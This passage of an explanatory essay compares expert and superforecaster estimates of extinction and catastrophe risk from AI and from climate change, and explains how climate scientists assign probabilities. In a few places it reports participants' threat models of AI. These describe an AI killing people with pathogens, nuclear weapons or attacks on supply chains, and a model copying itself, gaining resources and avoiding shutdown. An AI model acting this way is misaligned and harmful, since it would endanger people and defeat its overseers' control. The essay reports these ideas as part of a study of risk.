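| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100.

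The experts and superforecasters also spread the risk differently over time. The experts' forecast for 2050 matched a constant annual risk. At a constant annual risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would imply 1 − 0.9962^(28/78), or 0.14%, by 2050, because there are 28 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2050 and 78 years to the end of 2100. They gave only 0.03%, which puts more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk in the second half of the century.

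The superforecasters did not expect the same delay for a global catastrophe. Their estimate of 2.13% by 2100 would imply 0.77% by 2050 if the annual risk were constant, and they gave 0.73%. Perhaps they thought AI might become able to kill a tenth of humanity fairly soon, but would need much longer to be able to kill everyone.

The ranking of risks also depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but they put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. Dividing the medians suggests they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. The ranking of AI and climate change could reverse in the same way, so evidence about which is more likely to kill 10% of people does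 not show which is more likely to kill everyone.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences of powerful AI than about how soon it would arrive. The experts expected a system with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

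Hadshar's summary of the written arguments shows why someone could expect very capable AI and still doubt that it would cause extinction. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. People would also defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AIs. Worried participants answered that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies that don't exist yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. They added that it could kill people without intending to, by using up resources they need or changing the Earth's temperature to suit itself.

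The argument about remote populations is a good one against extinction, but it hardly applies to a global catastrophe, since an AI could kill 10% of humanity without harming anyone outside the big cities. This may help explain why the superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at more than five times the risk of extinction.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for human extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, so the AI experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Karger thinks the two groups agreed because the geological and astronomical record gives some idea of how often such events happen. No comparable record exists for advanced AI.

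The experts may still have been an unusual group. Karger calls them a convenience sample, drawn from about 500 people who applied. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes extinction risks seriously. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

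Selection could also have worked the other way. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who did may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts. Both could be too high or too low. The groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their records don't settle which group to believe. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

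### The missing climate question

The tournament recruited climate experts and included questions related to climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists renewable energy and carbon capture among the subjects of its short-range questions. These questions concern how fast the world cuts emissions or removes carbon dioxide, and the answers provide little evidence about whether warming could kill everyone.

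The most likely reason for the omission is that the five-year limit on a global catastrophe suits sudden disasters better than slow ones such as warming. The extinction question had no such limit, only a deadline of 2100. Many researchers think warming is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, so nearly all the forecasts on a climate question might have been close to zero.

Estimates of 0.38% for AI and 0.001% for climate change from the same superforecasters would still have allowed a direct comparison. Without such a pair of estimates, the tournament can't support the claim that forecasters rank AI above climate change as an extinction risk. The "non-anthropogenic" row in its results covers only dangers that humans do not cause, so it excludes human-caused climate change.

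While the tournament was running, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022). Climate change counted as a cause if it was necessary for the extinction, even if it was not sufficient. A nuclear war over a drying river would therefore have counted if it killed everyone and would not have happened without the warming. This rule avoids attributing every death to its immediate cause. But the site announced that it would not score the answers, so participants had no reward for answering carefully.

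### Why months of argument changed few minds

The tournament's designers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer. Between the first and last stages, the experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger gives the change little weight because news about AI may have influenced people during those months, and because so many experts dropped out that it is hard to measure how far the group moved. Karger and colleagues concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

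One possible explanation was that participants had not engaged with each other properly. They had dozens of questions to think about, and Karger says the online discussions ranged from excellent to something like two ten-year-olds arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with the adversarial collaboration, a smaller study that was only about AI.

The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by people in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

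At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so these numbers illustrate two positions rather than the range of expert opinion. They also include catastrophes other than extinction.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining gap. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points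 of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

The sceptics' estimates show why. According to Karger, they said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of it happening. In expectation, that possibility added less than 0.01 percentage points to their estimate. More generally, people who expected an event that would prove the other side right would already have moved toward that side.

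The sceptics were generally not persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views a great deal. The worried group would become less concerned if models kept improving for years without showing such abilities.

The two groups disagreed more deeply about what to treat as normal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the continents. Both are reasonable uses of history, but they lead to very different initial estimates of the risk.

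Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics seem to have expected that AI could be better than people at nearly all mental work for centuries without taking over this role.

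The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. This is partly unavoidable, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and that explanation usually takes several steps. But each added step makes an error more likely. The participants could not settle how much weight such arguments deserve in eight weeks of discussion, and Karger saw no evidence that they would have done so in a thousand hours.

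### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Respondents forecast the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, with the same 10% threshold and five-year limit as in the tournament, and gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

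| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raised the typical expert's estimate about fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before one could kill 10% of the world's population.

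Each of these figures assumes a particular scenario, so none is an overall forecast. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out everything in between, would get 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. The second row applies for someone confident of rapid progress.

The 2026 panel's estimates for 2050 and 2100 were no higher than those of the 2022 tournament's AI experts, even though only the panel was told to assume rapid progress. The tournament's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while the panel gave 5% and 10%. Only the panel's estimate for 2030 was higher, at 1% compared with 0.35%. Because different people answered, this doesn't prove that experts have become less worried about the longer term, but it doesn't support the idea that the typical expert's estimate for this century rose sharply as AI improved.

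The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The remaining 5 percentage points don't measure the risk from climate change, partly because they also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other danger. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war alone at 4%.

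Subtracting one median from another can also give a number that hardly anyone believes. Suppose three experts put the total risk at 12%, 15% and 30%, and the risk from AI at 10%, 2% and 28%. The medians are 15% and 10%, which leaves 5 percentage points for everything except AI. The experts' own figures for that remainder are 2, 13 and 2 points, with a median of 2.

The tournament's extinction forecasts show how misleading the subtraction can be. Superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%. Attributing the rest to climate change would make it a greater extinction risk than AI, but nothing in the tournament supports that conclusion. The organisers asked about the total separately and collected the figures for pathogens in a later survey.

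For the 2026 panel, the institute avoided this problem by calculating AI's share of each person's total before taking the median. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in almost every route to disaster. If they are right, it will become harder to separate AI catastrophes from others, and a war or famine that AI made worse could be counted as either.

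### Lower thresholds and higher probabilities

The same panel gave a much higher probability to a less extreme harm, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

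Fifty deaths is about one sixteen-millionth of the number needed for a global catastrophe. A headline saying that experts expect "major harm" from AI could therefore be accurate and still have almost no bearing on the risk of extinction. Superforecasters also do not dismiss AI's dangers in general, since they considered this smaller disaster more likely than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, however, they had considered catastrophe and extinction from AI much less likely than the experts had.

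In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published figures that can easily cause the same confusion. The figures come from a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI over three rounds, answering anonymously and revising their answers after reading each other's reasoning. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The probability for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

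The 2026 panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 1%, even with rapid progress. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths (about 0.01% of the world's population), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

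The financial threshold of $100 billion is even lower in practice. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the 2026 panel expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid. A loss of $100 billion would be very serious, but it is not far above that forecast for a single year of cybercrime.

The panel reported medians, while Saeri and colleagues reported averages across the experts, which a few very high answers can raise. They acknowledge that their categories of harm may not be equally severe, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

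The study did not ask about climate change, but its threshold of a million deaths over five years would suit a slow danger much better than the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity over the same period. Warming could pass the study's threshold, which averages 200,000 deaths a year, without coming close to the tournament's. Forecasters could therefore rate AI as the greater danger at one threshold and climate change at another without contradicting themselves.

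### Metaculus on the cause of a catastrophe

The most direct comparison of AI and climate change comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks what will have caused a global catastrophe if one occurs this century, with separate questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other possible causes.

In October 2024 the combined Metaculus forecast of 384 participants was a 30% chance that AI would be the cause. In December 2024 the forecast for climate change or geoengineering (deliberate attempts to alter the climate) was 9%, based on 265 participants. By these forecasts, AI was a little over three times as likely to be responsible. By June 2026 the AI forecast had fallen to 25%, with 468 participants, but the climate forecast may also have changed since 2024, so it is fairer to compare the two from late 2024. In an older snapshot, AI was at 34%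 and climate change or geoengineering at 6%, a ratio of nearly six to one.

The individual forecasts varied widely. Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 66.6% for AI and 2% to 25% for climate change or geoengineering, so the two ranges overlapped. Forecasts on separate questions are also not always consistent. In the older snapshot, the forecasts for AI, nuclear war, natural pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and "other" added up to 105% without counting engineered diseases, but they should total less than 100% if every catastrophe has one main cause.

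The wording of both questions leaves gaps. The AI question is about an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", which might exclude a dictator's AI weapons working exactly as intended. A nuclear war that began over failed harvests might count only as nuclear war and be left out of the climate figure. The climate figure does include the risk that an attempt to cool the planet goes wrong.

These percentages are also conditional on a catastrophe happening. Someone who put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 10% and accepted the late-2024 figures would give AI 3% and climate change or geoengineering 0.9%. Turning those into probabilities of extinction would require estimating, for each cause, how likely a disaster that has killed a tenth of humanity is to kill everyone else. For superforecasters in 2022, that step put AI ahead of nuclear war, and it could widen or narrow the gap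 between AI and climate change just as much.

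## How climate scientists put probabilities on warming

The Metaculus forecasters who rated AI a more likely cause of global catastrophe than climate change had no formula for calculating their percentages. Climate scientists who forecast warming are better placed because they can divide the problem into steps: how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much of it stays in the air, and how far the temperature then rises. Measurements and physics constrain the last two steps, but the first depends on what governments, companies and consumers decide to do.

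### From emissions to warming

In 2025 people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest annual emissions report. About 40 billion tonnes of this was CO2 itself, and the rest was methane and other gases, weighted by how strongly they warm the planet.

Land and ocean absorb about 56% of that CO2, a share that has hardly changed in sixty years, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021). The summary belongs to the physical-science part of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The other 44% accumulates in the atmosphere. At the current rate, emissions total about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 every five years, according to UNEP's summary of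 its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If 88 billion tonnes of that remain in the air, the concentration rises by about 11 parts per million (ppm), since it takes roughly 7.8 billion tonnes to add 1 ppm.

A simple approximation connects the concentration to the temperature:

equilibrium warming = S × log2(C/280)

C is the CO2 concentration in ppm, and 280 ppm is roughly its level before industrialisation. S is the climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of CO2 would eventually cause. The logarithm gives the number of doublings, each of which adds about the same amount of warming. Going from 280 to 560 ppm, for example, causes about as much warming as going from 560 to 1,120. A concentration of 700 ppm is 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings.

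| Climate sensitivity (S) | Place in the IPCC's range | Equilibrium warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | Bottom of the "very likely" range | 2.6°C |
| 2.5°C | Bottom of the "likely" range | 3.3°C |
| 3°C | Best estimate | 4.0°C |
| 4°C | Top of the "likely" range | 5.3°C |
| 5°C | Top of the "very likely" range | 6.6°C |

The same formula gives a quick check on UNEP's estimate that five more years of current emissions would add around 0.1°C to peak warming. With a sensitivity of 3°C, a rise from 430 ppm, about today's level, to 441 ppm adds 0.11°C.

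The approximation gives the eventual warming, not the warming in a particular year. At the 2019 concentration of 410 ppm, it gives 1.65°C for the best estimate of sensitivity, but the world in 2011–2020 was only 1.09°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Observed warming is lower because the oceans take centuries to warm fully and particles of air pollution reflect some sunlight back into space. Methane and other greenhouse gases, which the formula ignores, narrow the gap by adding warming. So the 6.6°C in the table is not a forecast for 2100, even if the concentration reaches 700 ppm by then.

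### What narrows the range of climate sensitivity

A US committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in 1979 that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, but gave no probability for that range. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability of at least 66%. Its 2021 report narrowed the 66% range to 2.5–4°C and added a 90% range of 2–5°C. The IPCC had high confidence in the lower end of the 90% range but only medium confidence in the upper end.

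High values of climate sensitivity are harder to exclude than low ones because the calculation divides by an uncertain number. Doubling CO2 traps about 4 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A warmer planet loses more heat to space, perhaps 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so the temperature must rise by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1°C, to restore the balance. If the true rate of heat loss could be 0.5 higher or lower, the sensitivity could be as low as 2.2°C (4 ÷ 1.8) or as high as 5°C (4 ÷ 0.8). An error of the same size can therefore raise the estimate by almost 2°C but lower it by less than 1°C, which gives the distribution a long upper tail.

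Much of the recent narrowing comes from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, a 2020 review by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues that combined three kinds of evidence. The first is the physics of feedbacks, such as how clouds change as the air warms, which researchers study with satellites and detailed models. The second is the thermometer record since the nineteenth century. The third is the climate of the distant past, which scientists reconstruct from ice cores and sediments.

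The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The thermometer record is direct evidence but does not rule out high values well, because models show that twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity were high. The best evidence against high values comes from the last ice age. If sensitivity were well above 4.5°C, the low CO2 levels and large ice sheets of the time should have made the planet colder than it was. All three kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C.

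Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds on each possible value by how well that value fits each independent observation. In a simplified example, sensitivity is either 3°C or 5°C, and both seem equally probable at first. If each of the three kinds of evidence is half as likely to arise at 5°C as at 3°C, the odds on 5°C fall to 1 to 2, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 8, which is a probability of 11%. But if all three relied on the same mistaken assumption, they would count as only one observation, and the probability would be 33%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence is independent.

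The result was a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7°C. When Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions to allow for mistakes the main calculation might miss, the 90% range widened to as much as 2.0–5.7°C. They admit that they had to judge some uncertainties subjectively. They also used climate models to help interpret all three kinds of evidence, so a fault in the models could affect them all.

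Climate probabilities are therefore subjective, like those for AI. But a climate scientist who believes in a sensitivity of 8°C has to explain why the ice age was not much colder, whereas there is no comparable test for an estimate that AI has a 50% chance, or a 0.01% chance, of causing extinction.

Evidence of this kind can also lead experts to give their own models less weight. The newest climate models available to the IPCC in 2021 had a higher average sensitivity than the previous generation, mainly because their clouds amplified warming more. For the first time in an IPCC report, Allan and colleagues combined the models' projections with observed warming and the separate assessment of sensitivity, which reduced the influence of models that warmed too much.

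### Where current policies lead

The latest estimates of warming by 2100 under current policies range from about 2.6 to 2.8°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways*, updated in November 2026, gives 2.7°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's October report, summarised its finding as warming below 2.8°C. Borenstein (2026) writes in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’* that a separate UNEP report in September gave 2.6°C.

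These figures may agree more or less closely than they appear to, because they may refer to different points on the probability distribution. Climate Action Tracker's figure is a median, so warming would have a 50% chance of exceeding it. UNEP's headline figures are usually temperatures that the world has a 66% chance of staying below. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C for current policies, while Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) listed UNEP's central estimate as 2.6°C. The choice of percentile alone can therefore produce a difference of 0.2°C.

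Governments could do better or worse than their current policies. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 but go no further, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets. Its estimate for current policies fell from around 3.6°C in 2015, according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*, to 2.6°C by 2025. Most of that fall reflects changes in expected human emissions. Rogelj blames the rollback of climate policies in the United States for most of the worsening in UNEP's outlook since 2025.

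The climate's response to emissions is also uncertain. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* describes a recent study from ETH Zurich in Switzerland that graded climate models by how well they reproduced recent trends in temperature and the planet's energy balance. The best performers projected more warming than the current consensus, and the study's leader, Gergana Gyuleva, expects 25% more for any given path of emissions. That would raise 2.7°C of warming to about 3.4°C. A single study should not displace an assessment based on three kinds of evidence, but it is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously.

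### Calibrated words and scenarios without probabilities

The IPCC uses ordinary words for probabilities but gives each a fixed meaning. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* uses this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
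| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap. An outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "extremely likely", and a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the estimated chance is 70% or 90%. The World Meteorological Organization avoids this problem by also giving the number. In May 2026 it called it "likely (75% chance)" that average warming over 2026–2030 would exceed 1.5°C, the Red Cross's Climate Centre reported.

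A "very likely" range of 2–5°C normally leaves a 5% chance that the value is below 2°C and a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. A "very likely" upper limit leaves a 10% chance of exceeding it. The IPCC used such one-sided limits when it assessed what the thermometer record and past climates each imply about sensitivity. The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Two claims can both be "very likely" while one has much weaker support, as with the two ends of the range for sensitivity.

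The 2021 report gave a range of warming for each of five illustrative scenarios, from very low to very high emissions. By 2081–2100, the very likely range is 1.0–1.8°C with very low emissions, 2.1–3.5°C with intermediate emissions and 3.3–5.7°C with very high emissions. Allan and colleagues explicitly did not assess how likely the scenarios were, so each range is a forecast conditional on its emissions scenario.

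Anyone who wants the overall chance of, say, more than 4°C of warming has to supply the missing probabilities for the emissions scenarios. Suppose the chance is 60% with very high emissions and 1% otherwise. A person who gives the very high scenario a 5% probability gets an overall chance of about 4%. Someone who gives it 20% gets nearly 13%, even though both calculations use the same physics.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether the IPCC should assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios. The climatologist Stephen Schneider warned in 2001 that if the experts gave none, readers would invent their own or treat every scenario as equally probable. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on social choices, so scientists can't assign frequencies to them as they can to natural events. Both had a point. Readers did treat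 the highest scenario as the expected future, and Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading because the coal use it required had become increasingly implausible.

Raftery and colleagues put probabilities on emissions in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), using a statistical model of population, income and the carbon emitted per dollar of output, fitted to data from 1960 to 2010. They got a median of 3.2°C of warming by 2100 and a 90% range of 2.0–4.9°C. Their method assumes that these quantities will keep changing roughly as they did in the past, and a sharp change in policy or technology would invalidate it. AI forecasters have a worse form of the same problem, because they must predict both what developers will build and how it will behave, and they have no equivalent of climate physics for predicting its behaviour.

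### Weighting experts by test questions

Models still can't reliably predict how fast the ice sheets will slide into the sea. When models fall short, climate researchers ask experts, as AI researchers do, but some use procedures more demanding than a survey. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best known of these in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

Cooke's method begins with test questions from the experts' own field whose answers only the organisers know. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The expert then answers the study's actual questions in the same way, and the organisers weight those answers according to how well the expert did on the test.

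If an expert's ranges are right, then on 20 test questions about one true answer should fall below the lower value, nine between the lower value and the median, nine between the median and the upper value, and one above the upper value. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that someone whose ranges were right would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with two, eight, eight and two true answers in the four intervals scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that five answers fall in each interval, scores 0.00014.

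The method multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a glaciologist could otherwise score well by giving very wide ranges. An expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, however famous they are.

Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested Cooke's performance weighting on 33 studies by repeatedly setting weights with some of the test questions and checking them against the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy with narrow ranges, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33. Equal weighting was better on accuracy alone, but performance weighting gave much narrower ranges without losing too much accuracy.

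Glaciologists' test questions are about the same ice whose future they have to forecast. A panel on AI could also use test questions, for example about investment or benchmark scores, but it is much less clear that people who answered them well would be good at judging whether AI will kill everyone.

#### Ice sheets

Jonathan Bamber and colleagues applied Cooke's method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They brought together 22 experts in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. The experts considered Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica separately, under 2°C and 5°C of warming.

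With 2°C of warming, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater were included, the chance of a total rise above 2 metres was more than 5%. At both temperatures, the ice-sheet figure with a 5% chance of being exceeded was more than three times the median, so a planner who used only the median would greatly underestimate the risk.

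Bamber's team also asked how the processes were related. If fast melting in Greenland tends to go with fast melting in Antarctica, very high totals are more likely than if the ice sheets behaved independently. Including these relationships increased the estimates by about 15%.

The experts had become less certain since an earlier round of assessments, mainly because new research had revealed ways in which ice might break up quickly. The IPCC handled the result cautiously in 2021. Its likely range for total sea-level rise by 2100 with very high emissions was about 0.6 to 1 metre, but it added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

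#### Tipping points

An earlier elicitation covered events even harder to model. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five possible large changes: a major reorganisation of the Atlantic ocean circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift in the El Niño cycle.

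Kriegler and colleagues let experts give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who knew little about the Amazon could answer "between 10% and 60%", which is more honest than answering 35%. The researchers used the low ends of these ranges to calculate a cautious minimum for the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. The minimum was 16% for warming of 2–4°C and 56% for warming above 4°C.

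Those temperatures are relative to the year 2000, when the world was about 0.85°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. On the scale that UNEP and the IPCC use, the middle band therefore starts at nearly 3°C, just above the median for current policies.

A probability for "at least one" event also depends on whether the events tend to happen together. If five events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 41% if they are independent, 10% if they always happen together, and 50% if no two ever happen together.

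Newer work relies less on asking people for probabilities. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of 16 possible tipping points, estimated the temperature at which each might start, and concluded that several could begin between 1.5 and 2°C. Jakob Deutloff, Hermann Held and Timothy Lenton (2025) then combined those thresholds with simulated temperatures. For a scenario close to current policies, they estimated a 62% probability of triggering a tipping point, averaged across the 16. This figure can't be compared directly with Kriegler's 16% because Kriegler's was a deliberate minimum, covered fewer changes and came from experts' answers in the 2000s.

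The full effects of crossing a tipping point can also come long afterwards. An ice sheet that passes its threshold this century may take many centuries to melt. A 62% chance of a tipping point is therefore little help in estimating how many people would die before 2100.

### Weitzman and the thick tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that economists who concentrated on the most probable amount of warming were ignoring the possibility that mattered most, the extreme warming in the long upper tail. From the studies available to the IPCC in 2007, he inferred a 5% chance that sensitivity was above 7°C and a 1% chance that it was above 10°C. He then made a rough allowance for further feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing ground, and suggested a 1% chance that warming would eventually exceed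 20°C.

His argument depends on how quickly the probabilities fall compared with how quickly the losses grow. A 1% chance of losing 100 units of welfare is an expected loss of 1 unit. If each successive disaster is ten times worse and a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected losses are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to about 1.11. If each is only ten times less likely, every disaster adds 1 unit and the total has no limit. The probability distribution in this second case has a "thick", or "fat", tail.

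Weitzman argued that climate change belongs in the second category. Scientists have limited data, so they are uncertain about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, and this makes the tail thicker. He also used a standard economic assumption that the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk, a result he called the dismal theorem.

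Another economist, William Nordhaus, gave the main reply. He pointed out that the infinite expected loss depends as much on the assumption about welfare as on the climate. If losing everything is infinitely bad, then people should spend nearly all their income to avoid even a minute chance of it from any source, including asteroids, and nobody behaves like that. If the worst outcome has a finite value, the expected loss is finite too. Nordhaus added that people can learn and change course. If the planet proved highly sensitive, governments would have decades in which to cut emissions faster.

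Weitzman accepted that a limit on the worst loss removes the infinity. He objected that the answer then depends heavily on where an economist sets the limit, and there is almost no evidence for where it should be. Both his objection and Nordhaus's criticism seem right. A cost-benefit calculation can depend mostly on outcomes too rare for anyone to have measured, but the theorem doesn't show that society should spend unlimited amounts on climate change.

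Estimates of the chance of very high climate sensitivity have also fallen since Weitzman wrote. He gave a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 7°C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 range implies about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. But the IPCC wrote that warming "substantially larger than the assessed very likely range" cannot be ruled out (quoted in ResilienceLinks' *Climate Change*).

The dismal theorem isn't specific to the climate. Weitzman included runaway computer systems in a short list of other possible catastrophes with thick tails, and he had no general way of ranking them. AI has no equivalent of climate sensitivity to measure, so new evidence can't thin its tail as the ice-age record has thinned the tail for warming.

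The calculation from emissions to warming gives probabilities for different temperature rises. With intermediate emissions, for example, the IPCC's range leaves about a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The calculation does not include an estimate of how likely warming of 3.5°C, or even 6°C, would be to kill everyone.

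## Estimates reasoned out for AI and climate change side by side

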